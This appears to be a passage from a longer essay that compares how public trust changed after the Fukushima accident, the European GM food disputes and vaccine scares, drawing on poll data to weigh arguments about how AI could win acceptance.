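Until 2012 Japan's reactor safety regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. The US Congress had abolished a similar arrangement in 1974. On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake sent a tsunami into the Fukushima Daiichi plant, which the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran. The flood knocked out the backup power for cooling, three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. Japan then shut down all 54 of its reactors, which had supplied about 30 percent of its electricity, and for a decade most Japanese people opposed restarting them. Germany, where no reactor had failed, decided to close all its reactors.

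### What the inquiries found

In July 2012, a commission appointed by the Japanese parliament called the accident man-made and blamed "collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO". TEPCO and NISA had known since 2006 that a tsunami high enough to reach the plant's buildings could cut off all power, and neither had fixed the problem. Years earlier, regulators had decided that plants need not prepare for a long blackout, and had asked the utilities to write the justification.

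The commission described a case of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the officials who are supposed to supervise it. The utilities knew far more about reactors than NISA did. They lobbied against new safety rules, partly because they feared the rules would interrupt operations or help people suing them. A second inquiry, which the cabinet set up, concluded that the companies and the government had come to believe their own assurances that a severe accident could not happen.

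TEPCO also had a record of dishonesty. In 2002 it admitted that it had falsified inspection records for years, and its president resigned. This conduct gave people good reason to distrust the company and its overseers after 2011, although nobody had doubted that the reactors produced electricity.

### A new regulator

In September 2012 Japan abolished NISA and created the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), an independent commission attached to the environment ministry. The NRA issued tougher standards in 2013 and required every existing reactor to meet them before restarting. In 2024 it turned down a reactor for the first time, at Tsuruga, where the operator could not rule out an active fault under the reactor building.

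Restarts have been slow. By March 2026, 15 reactors were running, according to *Nuclear reactor restart in Japan will likely displace natural gas electricity generation* (2026), an analysis by the US Energy Information Administration. *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026) gave the same total in October.

This is close to what Woods would recommend, and the NRA has shown that it will refuse a utility. Yet opposition to restarts stayed at 50 to 60 percent until about 2021. As in the United States, a better regulator did not win public acceptance within a few years.

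### Opinion on restarts

In June 2011, 74 percent of Japanese voters wanted to phase out nuclear power and 14 percent did not. A year later, 70 percent wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power, according to Pew Research Center's *Japanese Wary of Nuclear Energy* (2012).

The newspaper Asahi Shimbun has asked every year since 2013 whether the idle reactors should restart. World Nuclear News' *Poll finds record support for Japanese reactor restarts* covers the results up to 2023, and NAMPA's *Over Half of Japanese Support Restarting Nuclear Power Plants* (2026) has the latest one. Jiji Press' *Over 40 Pct Back Restart of Nuclear Plants* (2025) reports two polls by the news agency that asked a similar question. Bloomberg's *Most Japanese Back Nuclear Power for First Time Since Fukushima* reports a poll by the business newspaper Nikkei that asked whether reactors should restart if their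 safety could be ensured.

| Pollster | Date | For restarts | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asahi | 2013 | 28% | 50% to 60% |
| Asahi | 2022 | 38% | 47% |
| Asahi | February 2023 | 51% | 42% |
| Asahi | February 2024 | 50% | 35% |
| Asahi | February 2026 | 51% | 35% |
| Jiji | July 2022 | 48.4% | 27.9% |
| Jiji | December 2025 | 44.7% | 26.1% |
| Nikkei | September 2021 | 44% | not reported |
| Nikkei | March 2022 | 53% | 38% |

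Only figures from the same pollster are comparable. Asia Business Daily reports that the newspaper Sankei and the broadcaster FNN found 64.4 percent in favour in December 2025, the month of Jiji's second poll. That is almost 20 points above Jiji's figure. Nearly 30 percent of Jiji's respondents had no opinion or did not know, and a pollster who presses harder for an answer will record more support and more opposition.

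In Asahi's polls, support jumped by 13 points between 2022 and 2023 and has stayed level since. Opposition kept falling for another year, while the share without an opinion doubled from 7 to 14 percent. Jiji's figures barely moved, and sampling error alone could explain its drop of under four points. Comparing Asahi's 51 percent in 2023 with Jiji's 44.7 percent in 2025 would misleadingly suggest that support was collapsing.

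The jump came as energy prices soared after Russia invaded Ukraine. In Asahi's 2023 poll, 81 percent said energy costs had become a greater burden. Reactors had been restarting since 2015 without a serious accident, but that had hardly changed opinion.

This fits poorly with Amodei's claim. Nuclear power supplied only 9 percent of Japan's electricity in 2024, so support rose while most of the benefit was missing. People seem to have valued the reactors more once they were paying for the lack of them. Support for new reactors was weaker, and Asahi's respondents split 45 to 46 on building them in 2023. But in July 2026 the government set a target of replacing as many as 14 reactors by the 2050s, according to nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026). Japan still has no final disposal site for its high-level waste.

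Younger people are the most supportive of restarting reactors. In Asahi's 2026 poll, 66 percent of those aged 18 to 29 were in favour, according to National Herald's *Japan slowly returns to nuclear power 15 years after Fukushima disaster*. The oldest of them were about 15 when the reactors melted down. Their support could be due to either their age or their generation.

### Kashiwazaki-Kariwa

National polls mostly reach people who live far from any reactor. TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, in Niigata prefecture on the Sea of Japan, is the largest nuclear plant in the world. It sends its electricity to the Tokyo region, so Niigata bears most of the risk but gets little of the power.

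In the autumn of 2025 the prefecture surveyed people living within 30 kilometres of the plant. Sixty-one percent said the conditions for a restart had not been met and 39 percent said they had, according to Jiji Press' *Over 60 Pct Negative about Restart of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Nuclear Plant* (2025). However, 57 percent disagreed with the statement that the plant should stay shut whatever measures TEPCO took. Many residents would apparently accept a restart if they believed the conditions had been met. In an earlier survey in the same series, nearly 70 percent were worried about TEPCO in particular running the plant.

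Residents near the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant had recent reasons to distrust TEPCO. In 2021 the Nuclear Regulation Authority barred the company from moving fuel there because an employee had used a colleague's identity card to enter the control room and intruder detectors had been out of order. The ban made a restart impossible until it was lifted in December 2023. Igwe's *Japan Restarts World's Largest Nuclear Plant, Testing Public Trust After Fukushima* reports that staff have also lost confidential documents and mishandled sensitive data. Local distrust predates these lapses. Shaun Burnie of Greenpeace, who worked in Niigata from the 1990s until 2019, attributes opposition there to "a fundamental lack of trust in TEPCO" and decades of cover-ups (Ryall, 2025, *Japan*).

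TEPCO promised Niigata prefecture 100 billion yen over ten years, about what it expects to earn in one year from running two of the plant's reactors. In Slovic's questionnaire, charitable gifts raised trust least and giving local people the power to close a plant raised it most. Niigata's residents did not get that power directly. Campaigners collected about 143,000 signatures for a referendum, but the prefectural assembly rejected it in April 2025. The governor approved the restart in November, and the assembly backed him in December.

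Elected politicians made the decision, which gives it some procedural legitimacy, but most people nearby had said they opposed it. Some residents had reasons to want the plant open. Kenichi Yasuda, an academic in the neighbouring prefecture, told Ryall that jobs are scarce there and that local people are worried but not completely opposed.

Kashiwazaki-Kariwa unit 6 was the first TEPCO reactor to run since the Fukushima disaster. TEPCO planned to start it on 20 January 2026, but a faulty safety alarm delayed the start by a day, according to World Nuclear News' *Tepco restarts Kashiwazaki-Kariwa reactor*. A few hours after the reactor started, another alarm sounded and TEPCO suspended the restart. Investigators found no danger inside or outside the plant, and TEPCO tried again on 9 February, according to Nuclear News' *New PM, restarts, ongoing cleanup on 15th anniversary of Fukushima accident*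 (2026).

A worse scandal emerged at another company the same month. Chubu Electric, which owns the Hamaoka plant southwest of Tokyo, had given the NRA data that understated how hard an earthquake might shake the site. Outside lawyers concluded in September 2026 that the company had manipulated the data, and Chubu withdrew its applications to restart two reactors, according to Japan Today's *Chubu Electric withdraws applications for Hamaoka nuclear reactors restart*. It had filed them in 2014 and 2015, so the review had lasted about a decade before the deception became public.

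Asahi polled Japan a few weeks after the news broke, and support for restarting reactors was one point higher than in 2024. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that a single scandal destroys public support. But the question was about reactors, and people may have come to think less of the utilities without changing their minds about nuclear power.

### Trust in the regulator and the utilities

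A few Japanese surveys measure trust directly, and the most useful is JAERO's *2024年度 原子力に関する世論調査* (2025). JAERO is a foundation that spreads information about nuclear energy and works with the power companies. In October 2024 it asked 1,200 people whether they could trust four groups on the future of nuclear power.

| Group | Trust | Distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear experts | 57.7% | 6.9% |
| Companies that run the plants | 28.4% | 21.9% |
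| Local government | 22.7% | 19.9% |
| National government | 15.3% | 32.2% |

In the same survey, 58.1 percent of respondents accepted the use of nuclear power for the time being, though most of them wanted to phase it out eventually. Another 4.9 percent wanted to close the plants at once. Almost four times as many people accepted nuclear power as trusted the national government, and twice as many accepted it as trusted the operators. If JAERO's ties to the industry biased the results, they probably made trust look higher than it was.

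A record 33.1 percent of respondents said they did not know what Japan should do about nuclear power, up from 20.6 percent in 2014. The most common reason, given by a third of them, was that they could not tell which information to believe. Some of the growing indecision in the restart polls may reflect similar distrust of information.

Trust in all four groups has tended to rise since 2020, although it slipped for the companies and both levels of government in 2024. Acceptance rose in the same years, so the survey cannot show whether trust increased acceptance or resulted from it.

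The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) commissioned an online survey of 7,100 people in every prefecture, reported in *令和７年度原子力施設等防災対策等委託費（原子力規制委員会広報総合評価・分析）事業報告書* (2026). Thirty-eight percent trusted the NRA as a source of information on nuclear matters, 15 percent did not, and 47 percent chose neither. Those who trusted it tended to write about its independence and expertise, while those who didn't tended to write about the government, the accident and lies.

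Half of the people who had heard of the NRA trusted it, compared with 22 percent of those who had not. The consultants advised the NRA to make itself better known. That may help, but the gap may also exist because people who already think well of public bodies are more likely to remember their names. The share of people who have heard of the NRA has fallen from 70 or 80 percent in its early years to somewhat over half.

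The NRA is unusually open and streams most of its meetings. Its most watched video of the year, with 4,740 views, was the meeting where commissioners first discussed the Hamaoka fraud. With so few viewers, this openness can only build trust indirectly, through journalists and campaigners who watch on the public's behalf.

### Germany

Germans had been arguing about nuclear power since the 1970s. A government of Social Democrats and Greens agreed with the utilities in 2000 to phase it out, and Angela Merkel's government postponed the closures in the autumn of 2010. Within days of the Fukushima accident, Merkel suspended the postponement and took the oldest reactors offline. In June 2011 the German parliament voted 513 to 79 to close the rest by the end of 2022.

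After Fukushima, Germany decided to close its reactors even though they were no less safe than before, had benefited the country for decades, and had been supplying more than a fifth of its electricity.

German opinion turned in 2022, when Russia cut off most of its gas supply to the country. That August, a regular poll by the broadcaster ARD found that only 15 percent wanted to close the last three reactors on schedule. Another 41 percent wanted to run them for a few more months, and 41 percent wanted to use nuclear power in the long term. The government gave the reactors an extra three and a half months. When they shut down in April 2023, 59 percent told ARD's pollsters that the closure was wrong and 34 percent said it was right. Adults under 35 leaned towards closing them, the reverse of the pattern in Japan, so being young does not by itself make people favour nuclear power.

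Japan had rebuilt its regulator and Germany had not, but opinion in both countries swung towards nuclear power during the same energy crisis. This suggests that the need for energy increased acceptance more than institutional reform did. ARD asked Germans about the reactors, so its results are not evidence that they came to trust the companies or the state more.

### Why the same accident had different effects

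Bauer, Gylstorff and colleagues (2018), in *The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe*, gathered polls from dozens of countries between 1977 and 2016. They measured acceptance as the share in favour among people who took a side. In the median country, acceptance fell by 11 points after Three Mile Island, 33 after Chernobyl and 16.5 after Fukushima. They left Japan out of their analysis of Fukushima because people experience an accident at home differently.

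Bauer and his colleagues found that the best predictor of a country's reaction to Fukushima was its reaction to Chernobyl 25 years before. Across the 11 countries with data on both accidents, the correlation between the two drops was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. They attribute this to cultural memory, meaning a society interprets a new accident through the stories it tells about the last one. They found no dependable effect of distance from Fukushima, although an earlier study had suggested that people farther away reacted more strongly, perhaps because they had less reliable information.

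The correlation is based on only eleven countries, and Italy, which had by far the largest drop both times, must account for much of it. Lasting differences between countries, such as the strength of their anti-nuclear movements, could produce the same pattern even if memory played no role. Other results in the study are less stable. A rise in acceptance before 2011 went with a slightly smaller drop after Fukushima across 31 countries, but with a larger drop in the smaller groups studied more closely.

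High acceptance before Fukushima did not prevent a steep fall afterward. In Bulgaria, Hungary, Lithuania and Romania, where nuclear power had been popular, acceptance fell by an average of 42 points. In Finland it fell by only 7, and Finns distinguished sharply between Japanese reactors and their own.

Falling support does not explain Germany's decision either. Bauer and his colleagues grouped Germany with France, Denmark and the United States, where acceptance fell by about 22 points on average, but neither France nor the United States gave up nuclear power. Germany already had a strong Green party and a phase-out plan that its government had only just postponed. It also had an important state election two weeks after the accident, in which the Greens finished second but went on to lead the state's government. Many German voters had for years wanted the country to give up nuclear power,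 and the accident gave politicians a reason to do it.

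## Genetically modified food in Europe and the United States

GM food has never had an accident like Chernobyl. Americans have eaten it since the mid-1990s, and a 2016 review by the US National Academies found no good evidence that approved GM foods are more dangerous than conventional ones. Yet in a 2001 poll, 71 percent of respondents in the European Union (EU) said they did not want such food. By then, GM crops had helped farmers but given most shoppers no noticeable benefit.

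### Mad cows and unlabelled soya

On 20 March 1996 Britain's health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that ten people had probably caught a new form of a fatal brain disease from cattle with bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. Ministers had insisted for years that British beef was safe, and in 1990 one of them had offered his four-year-old daughter a burger in front of press cameras.

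A few weeks after Dorrell's statement, the EU approved imports of a soya bean that the American company Monsanto had modified to survive its own weedkiller. The first cargoes arrived that autumn, mixed with ordinary beans. EU law did not require a label, and manufacturers used soya in so many processed foods that shoppers could hardly avoid it.

The usual explanation of what followed combines these two events. Bonny (2003) argues in *Why are most Europeans opposed to GMOs?* that mad cow disease, HIV-contaminated blood and asbestos had already convinced many French people that companies and officials sometimes disregard health risks to protect economic or political interests. She also attributes the opposition partly to campaigners. Greenpeace's French branch was in serious financial trouble before it took up GM food, and the campaign helped rescue it.

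*Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (Marris, Wynne and colleagues, 2001), usually known as the PABE study, rejects the idea that citizens trusted regulators until the mad cow disease (BSE) scandal. With funding from the European Commission, the researchers held 55 focus groups in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain between September 1998 and October 1999. They also interviewed officials, scientists, companies and campaigners about what the public thought. They listed the idea about BSE among ten "myths" that these insiders believed about ordinary people.

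The focus groups talked about BSE a great deal, but they treated it as a typical example of how institutions behave and mentioned many similar cases. They did not think officials had learned the right lessons, so they expected GM food to be handled the same way. On this view, the scandal destroyed much less trust than officials thought, because people had not trusted them much to begin with.

The groups made very similar arguments in all five countries, even though Germany, Italy and Spain had not yet found BSE in cattle born on their own farms. This supports the PABE study's conclusion. But the groups first met two and a half years after Dorrell's statement, and people who had lived through the scandal may have remembered themselves as more sceptical than they had been. BSE probably made the dispute over GM food worse without being its main cause. Americans later turned against GM food as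 well, without a comparable scandal.

A new agency and better communication might repair trust broken by a scandal, but if people are judging institutions on a long record, only a long record of better conduct will help. Marris and her colleagues suggest admitting past errors, punishing mismanagement and fraud heavily, and explaining how officials weigh competing interests. Their participants did not demand zero risk and assumed that science cannot foresee everything, but they distrusted officials who denied being uncertain.

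### The freeze and the law

The EU responded by halting approvals of new GM products after April 1998, and in June 1999 its environment ministers turned the pause into an unofficial moratorium. Large supermarkets promised to keep GM ingredients out of their own-brand products, and manufacturers changed their recipes.

The EU then passed some of the world's strictest rules. A 2001 law tightened the approval of GM crops. Two 2003 regulations required companies to trace GM ingredients from the farm to the shop, and to label any food in which GM material made up more than 0.9 percent of an ingredient. Approvals resumed in 2004, but shops still had little reason to stock food with the label. European farmers grow only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain.

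The law did not persuade most Europeans to support GM food. In the 2010 Eurobarometer, 61 percent disagreed that companies should be encouraged to develop it, and 23 percent agreed. Strict rules may have made the regulators more trustworthy, but labelled GM food rarely reached the shops, so few Europeans had experience of it that might have changed their minds.

### Why people accepted medicines

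Eurobarometer surveys had asked about biotechnology since the early 1990s. Bonny reports that in the 2001 survey of about 16,000 people, 56 percent thought GM food was dangerous, 17 percent did not, and 27 percent did not know. Ninety-five percent wanted the right to choose whether to eat it. In 1999, 30 percent agreed that industry was doing a good job for society by developing biotechnology products, and 38 percent disagreed. In France, 25 percent agreed and 51 percent disagreed.

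The same surveys found that people were much happier about medicines made using genetic modification. Scientists and officials concluded that Europeans accept GM medicine and reject GM food, and many explained this by saying that GM drugs benefit patients but GM soya beans do nothing for shoppers.

Marris and her colleagues found that their focus groups preferred medical uses of genetic modification to food uses, though they were critical of some GM medicines. Personal benefit was one reason, but not the main one. The groups also thought that patients get more information and choice than shoppers, that regulators test drugs more strictly and keep checking them after they go on sale, and that drug companies have better motives than food companies. If this is right, the public accepted GM medicines partly because it had more confidence in how medicine is regulated, which is closer to Woods's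 explanation than to Amodei's.

### Benefits that shoppers did not see

The first successful GM crops were designed for farmers. They survived weedkiller or produced their own insecticide, and they made money for growers and for the companies that sold the seed. A 2014 review of 147 studies by the agricultural economists Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim found that adopting GM crops raised farmers' profits by 68 percent on average and cut the quantity of pesticide they used by 37 percent. These benefits were real, but European shoppers would not have noticed them. Participants in the PABE groups asked why anyone needed GM food, who would benefit and who had decided to develop it.

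Scientists put the human insulin gene into bacteria in 1978, and American regulators approved the resulting drug in 1982. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026), in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, still use it as their familiar example of genetic modification. Millions of diabetics depended on it when GM soya arrived in 1996, but this obvious benefit did not make Europeans trust GM food. One reason is that most people in the focus groups did not know GM medicines were already on the market. Similarly, patients might be glad of a cancer drug designed with AI without thinking any better of AI or the companies behind it.

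Some GM foods did benefit consumers. In 1996 two British supermarkets, Sainsbury's and Safeway, started selling a purée made from GM tomatoes. It was clearly labelled and cheaper than ordinary purée, and shoppers bought about 1.8 million tins. The supermarkets dropped it after newspapers ran alarmed coverage of GM food in early 1999. A lower price and an honest label were enough to get people to use the product for three years, but they did not protect it from a wider scare that had little to do with tomatoes.

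Golden Rice should have helped win public support for GM crops, because it was designed to prevent vitamin A deficiency, which blinds hundreds of thousands of children every year, mostly in poor countries. Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer, who announced it in 2000, modified the rice to make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. But the Philippines did not approve it for farming until 2021, and a court there revoked the permit in 2024 after opponents sued. Supporters blame campaigners and regulators for the delay, although the developers also took years to breed varieties that yielded well.

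The conduct of one trial also damaged Golden Rice's reputation. In 2008, researchers led by a scientist at Tufts University in Massachusetts fed the rice to Chinese schoolchildren without properly telling their parents that it was genetically modified. China dismissed three officials over the trial, and the journal that published the results later retracted the paper. The rice appears to have been a good source of vitamin A, and no child is known to have been harmed, but the parents had good reason to be angry because nobody had given them a real choice.

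Promises about helping poor countries had been badly received in Europe even before this. The PABE groups liked the idea of better harvests for poor farmers but doubted that it would happen, and they saw the slogan that GM crops would "feed the world" as manipulative marketing. Amodei says the public hears the promise that AI will cure cancer in much the same way. So few people have ever eaten Golden Rice that we can't use it to judge whether keeping such a promise would have changed minds.

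People also seem more willing to accept a technology when they feel they need it, as they were with nuclear power. Seed World's *New Report Highlights Trust Gap in Agricultural Innovation* describes a 2025 survey of more than 13,000 people in 13 countries, which found less enthusiasm for new farming technology than for new health technology. People in rich countries considered food security less urgent than health care. The survey was conducted by the investment arm of Bayer, which sells both seeds and drugs, with the consultancy Boston Consulting Group and the pollster Ipsos.

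### American opinion

Americans were more relaxed about GM food at first. The International Food Information Council, a group with food industry funding, put the same questions to about 1,000 people in several years between 1997 and 2002. Bonny notes that far more said they would buy GM food than said they would not, though the gap narrowed a little. The questions mentioned the advantages of GM food, so the trend is more reliable than the percentages.

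In 2014, 88 percent of the members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science considered GM food safe to eat, compared with 37 percent of American adults, according to the Pew Research Center. In Pew's 2020 report on 20 countries, only 27 percent of Americans considered it safe. This ten-point fall looks like strong evidence that confidence was declining. Woods uses GM polls to argue that trust depends on institutions.

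Most of that fall probably came from a change in the question. In 2014 people had to choose between safe and unsafe, and only about 6 percent refused. The later survey also let people say they did not know enough to answer, and 33 percent did. The share calling GM food unsafe fell too, from 57 to 38 percent. Among people who took a side, the share calling it safe was 39 percent in 2014 and about 42 percent in the later survey.

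American opinion nonetheless became more negative. The share of Americans who told Pew that GM foods are worse for people's health than other foods rose from 39 percent in 2016 to 49 percent in 2018 and 51 percent in 2019. The University of Vermont's *Mandatory labels reduce GMO food fears* likewise described opposition in 2018 as having grown steadily for a decade. Americans became more suspicious of GM food while eating more of it than almost anyone, since GM crops covered most of the country's maize and soya fields throughout those years.

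### The Vermont labels

Many scientists and food companies feared that a label might look like a warning and frighten people away from safe food. Jayson Lusk, an agricultural economist, admitted in *GMO labels*, a post on his blog, that he too had expected labels to raise concern. He then helped to test that expectation in the only American state that had tried labels.

Vermont's 2014 labelling law took effect on 1 July 2016 and required packaged GM food to carry a short statement such as "produced with genetic engineering". Congress overrode the law later that month, but the labels stayed on many packets for months. *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food* (Kolodinsky and Lusk, 2018) compared five surveys of Vermont with five of the rest of the country, 7,871 responses in all. Scores ran from 1 (most favourable to GM food) to 5 (most hostile).

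| Survey | Vermont, opposition to GM food | Rest of the US, concern about GM food |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 3.74 | 3.19 |
| March 2015 | 3.78 | 3.34 |
| March 2016 | 4.01 | 3.16 |
| November 2016, after labels | 3.47 | 3.36 |
| March 2017, after labels | 3.72 | 3.19 |

Their method, called difference-in-differences, uses the rest of the country to estimate what would have happened in Vermont without labels. Vermont's average score fell by 0.24 points between the surveys before and after the labels, while the average elsewhere rose by 0.04. The difference between the two changes, 0.28 points, is the simplest estimate of the labels' effect. When Kolodinsky and Lusk also allowed Vermont and the rest of the country to follow separate trends over time, the estimate grew to 0.59 points, which is the basis for their headline finding that labels cut opposition by 19 percent.

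Kolodinsky and Lusk got 19 percent by dividing 0.59 by 3.08, Vermont's predicted score after the labels, so it is not the share of opponents who changed their minds. Dividing by the score their model predicts without labels would give 16 percent. Because the score starts at 1, neither percentage has an obvious meaning.

The table also suggests that the effect was brief. Opposition in Vermont jumped just before the law took effect, dropped after the labels appeared, and by March 2017 was back within 0.03 points of its level three years earlier. The rest of the country also ended where it had started. The larger estimate assumes that opposition would have kept rising without the labels, but the early jump might have been a passing reaction to news about the law.

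The two surveys also used different methods and asked different questions. Interviewers telephoned people in Vermont and asked whether they supported or opposed GM ingredients in the food supply. The national survey was online and asked how worried people were that GM food would be a health hazard in the next two weeks. Kolodinsky and Lusk argue that this does not matter, because each group answered the same question every time. Their argument accounts for a constant gap between the two questions, but not for the possibility that the same news changes opposition and worry by different amounts.

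The study is still good evidence against the fear that labels would cause a panic, since opposition did not rise in either survey after labels appeared. Lusk called Vermont a good natural experiment in Purdue University's *Labeling decreases opposition to genetically engineered food* (2018). Kolodinsky and Lusk suggest that labels may give people a sense of control or improve trust, but they did not measure either. Marris and her colleagues had found that people wanted labels for reasons beyond protecting their own health. A label would let them boycott a company, help officials trace any harm, and show that the producers had nothing to hide.

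### Opponents whom no benefit would move

Some people who object to GM food may not change their minds if the product improves. In *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food in the United States* (2016), the psychologists Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin surveyed Americans chosen to match the country's population by age, sex and income. They found that 64 percent opposed GM food. Of those opponents, 71 percent, or about 45 percent of everyone surveyed, agreed that it should be prohibited however great the benefits and however small the risks.

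These absolute opponents were also more easily disgusted in general and more disgusted by the idea of eating GM food. Disgust predicted support for legal restrictions even after the researchers controlled for people's views of the risks and benefits. Other psychologists have disputed this part of the study, arguing that its questionnaire did not measure disgust properly.

The study is better evidence that many people don't weigh risks against benefits when they think about GM food than that 45 percent of Americans could never change their minds. If that many really would refuse GM food whatever its benefits, Amodei's approach would have little chance with it, but agreeing with a survey statement doesn't commit anyone to acting on it. Many of the 45 percent must have been eating GM ingredients every day, and some were presumably taking GM insulin. An absolute opponent might relent if a child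 needed a GM medicine, or might decide that medicine is a different matter.

### Britain's Food Standards Agency

Britain did more than most countries to repair its institutions after BSE. Until 2000 the agriculture ministry was responsible for both promoting farming and keeping food safe, much as the old American and Japanese nuclear regulators both promoted and supervised their industry. In April 2000 the government moved responsibility for food safety to a new body, the Food Standards Agency (FSA), which reports to Parliament through health ministers and holds its board meetings in public.

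In 2020 the agency's own regular survey, Food and You 2, found that more than three-quarters of people who knew something about the FSA trusted it to make sure that food is safe and is what it says it is. By early 2024 the figure had slipped to about 70 percent. These figures leave out people who had never heard of the FSA, and there is no matching figure for the old ministry, so nobody can say exactly how much trust the reform won. The rebound in British confidence that James and Marks found after 1999 is consistent with the reform having raised trust, although their question also covered companies and universities.

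Britain's food regulator, the FSA, is the best support so far for Woods's view that good institutions can earn trust without any new benefit from the technology, but that trust did not make people want GM food. In 2003, the government held a national debate called GM Nation?, and more than 80 percent of the roughly 37,000 people who returned a questionnaire were unhappy about eating GM food. The share among the whole public was probably lower, because people with strong views were more likely to reply. Still, supermarkets saw no demand, and GM food stayed off the shelves.

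### Gene-edited plants in 2026

Breeders can now make small, precise changes to a plant's own DNA without adding genes from unrelated species. In 2018 the EU's top court ruled that the GM rules cover plants made this way. After eight years of argument, EU lawmakers adopted a looser law on 17 June 2026. According to the European Commission, it came into force on 16 July 2026, but the old rules still apply until 17 July 2028.

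The law divides the plants into two categories, according to the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026). Category 1 plants have a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced, and are exempt from most GM rules. All other plants fall into category 2, which still requires risk assessment, authorisation and labels. Plants that tolerate weedkiller or make a known insecticide cannot enter category 1, however small the change. The first GM crops had these traits, so category 1 favours plants with other uses. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* (2026) lists low-gluten wheat, disease-resistant potatoes and drought-tolerant maize among the examples from outside Europe.

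Bags of category 1 seed will carry a label, and the public can look up the varieties in a database, but food made from them will carry no label in shops. Critics immediately criticized this, and EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) published the complaint that Parliament had failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. Since November 2025, companies in England have also been able to sell food from gene-edited plants without a label once the FSA has cleared it.

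In a Eurobarometer published in October 2026, 85 percent of respondents demanded clear labelling of innovative foods (Sandra M.G., 2026, *Alimentos innovadores*). The survey covered gene-edited crops along with meat grown from cells and food made with microbes, so it is only a rough guide to opinion on the new law. Bambridge-Sutton (2026), in *European consumers see potential in innovative foods*, reported that 51 percent had a negative view of such foods and 19 percent a positive one. The Cyprus News Agency (2026) gave the same negative figure but put the positive one at 39 percent. In Bambridge-Sutton's article, 72 percent of people who felt well informed had a positive view, as did 27 percent of the rest. Since 72 percent of Europeans did not feel well informed, the overall positive share comes to about 40 percent, so the higher figure must be right.

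In the same survey, 35% said they would eat more innovative food if it reduced the use of pesticides, fertilisers or antibiotics. Europe Data's *Some 68% of Europeans believe food innovation can assist farmers* (2026) reports that some 68% thought food innovation could help producers cope with problems such as climate change and pests. Many people therefore see a benefit, at least for farmers, but still dislike the food.

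Opinions differ much more by level of trust in the food system. Protein Production Technology covered a 2025 survey of nearly 20,000 people in 18 European countries. Among those who trusted the food system, 38 percent were open to new kinds of food, compared with 6 percent of those with low trust. Trust may make people more open to new food, or cautious people may be wary of both new food and the food system. Overall openness rose from 28 percent in 2024 to 31 percent in 2025, but willingness to try several products, including cultivated meat, fell.

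Patents also cause suspicion. Before the vote, campaigners released a poll by the German firm Civey, and a spokesman for the charity Oxfam Novib told EUbusiness that most EU citizens are very critical of patents on natural traits. The new law does not allow patents on traits that occur in nature, but it does allow them on other gene-edited plants, with a voluntary code of conduct to encourage fair licences for breeders. Unlabelled gene-edited food will probably not reach European shops before 2028. When it does, shoppers may again ask who benefits from it and why nobody told them it was gene-edited.

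## Childhood and HPV vaccine scares that ended in recovery or lasting loss

Parents who refuse a vaccine may leave a child exposed to paralysis, measles or cancer, whereas European shoppers who refuse GM food give up very little. Vaccines are also Woods's best evidence that people can lose trust in something that works. In 1955 a faulty polio vaccine paralysed American children, yet that summer only about one parent in five seemed not to want it. In Britain, Japan, Ireland and Denmark, acceptance fell much further for vaccines that had not caused the harms people feared, and in Japan it has still not fully recovered.

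The table shows uptake, the share of eligible children who had at least one dose. Nobody measured polio vaccination that way in 1955, so the first row uses what parents told pollsters.

| Vaccine and place | Before the scare | Lowest point | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polio, United States | 84% planned to vaccinate their child (April 1955) | 42% of parents had vaccinated a child or expected to that year (summer 1955) | Most children had a dose by 1956 |
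| MMR, England, at age 2 | About 92% (mid-1990s) | Just under 80% (2003-04) | 87.9% (2025-26) |
| HPV, Japan | 70% to 80% | Under 1% | 39% (2024) |
| HPV, Ireland | Over 85% | 55% (2016) | 73% (2024) |
| HPV, Denmark | About 95% | 47% (2016) | 89% (2024) |

### The Cutter incident

American regulators licensed Jonas Salk's polio vaccine on 12 April 1955. Manufacturers were supposed to kill the poliovirus in it with formaldehyde, but some batches from Cutter Laboratories, one of six licensed manufacturers, contained live virus. By 25 April doctors were reporting polio in children who had just had the injection, and investigators traced most of the cases to Cutter. Its contaminated batches paralysed around 164 people and killed 10, according to DocsTeach's *Press Release Statement by the President About the Polio Vaccine Situation*.

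Cutter recalled its vaccine on 27 April. On 8 May the Surgeon General, Leonard Scheele, stopped the national programme while inspectors checked every manufacturer's plant. In *Disease Detectives Called in to Solve Polio Scare*, the epidemiologist Neal Nathanson recalls people asking how they could know any other vaccine was safe if this one was not.

Time's *Cutter Verdict* reported that the Public Health Service blamed "inadequate inactivation" of the virus, which its own safety tests had missed because of "fundamental weaknesses". New rules required manufacturers to filter the virus again partway through inactivation and to test larger samples for live virus. Vaccination resumed within weeks, and by mid-July officials had cleared a sizeable supply.

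Parents reacted more calmly than the scale of the disaster would suggest. In April, 84 percent of Americans had told Gallup they planned to have their child vaccinated, according to Marist Poll's *Time Machine*. That summer the National Opinion Research Center (NORC) at the University of Chicago interviewed a national sample of adults. NORC's *Public Attitudes Toward Polio Vaccine* (1956) reports that 42 percent of parents had vaccinated a child or expected to that year. The two figures can't be compared directly because the questions differed. Most of the other parents said their child was the wrong age or they could not get the vaccine. Only 17 percent mentioned doubts or fears, and about half of those seemed to have lost faith in the vaccine altogether.

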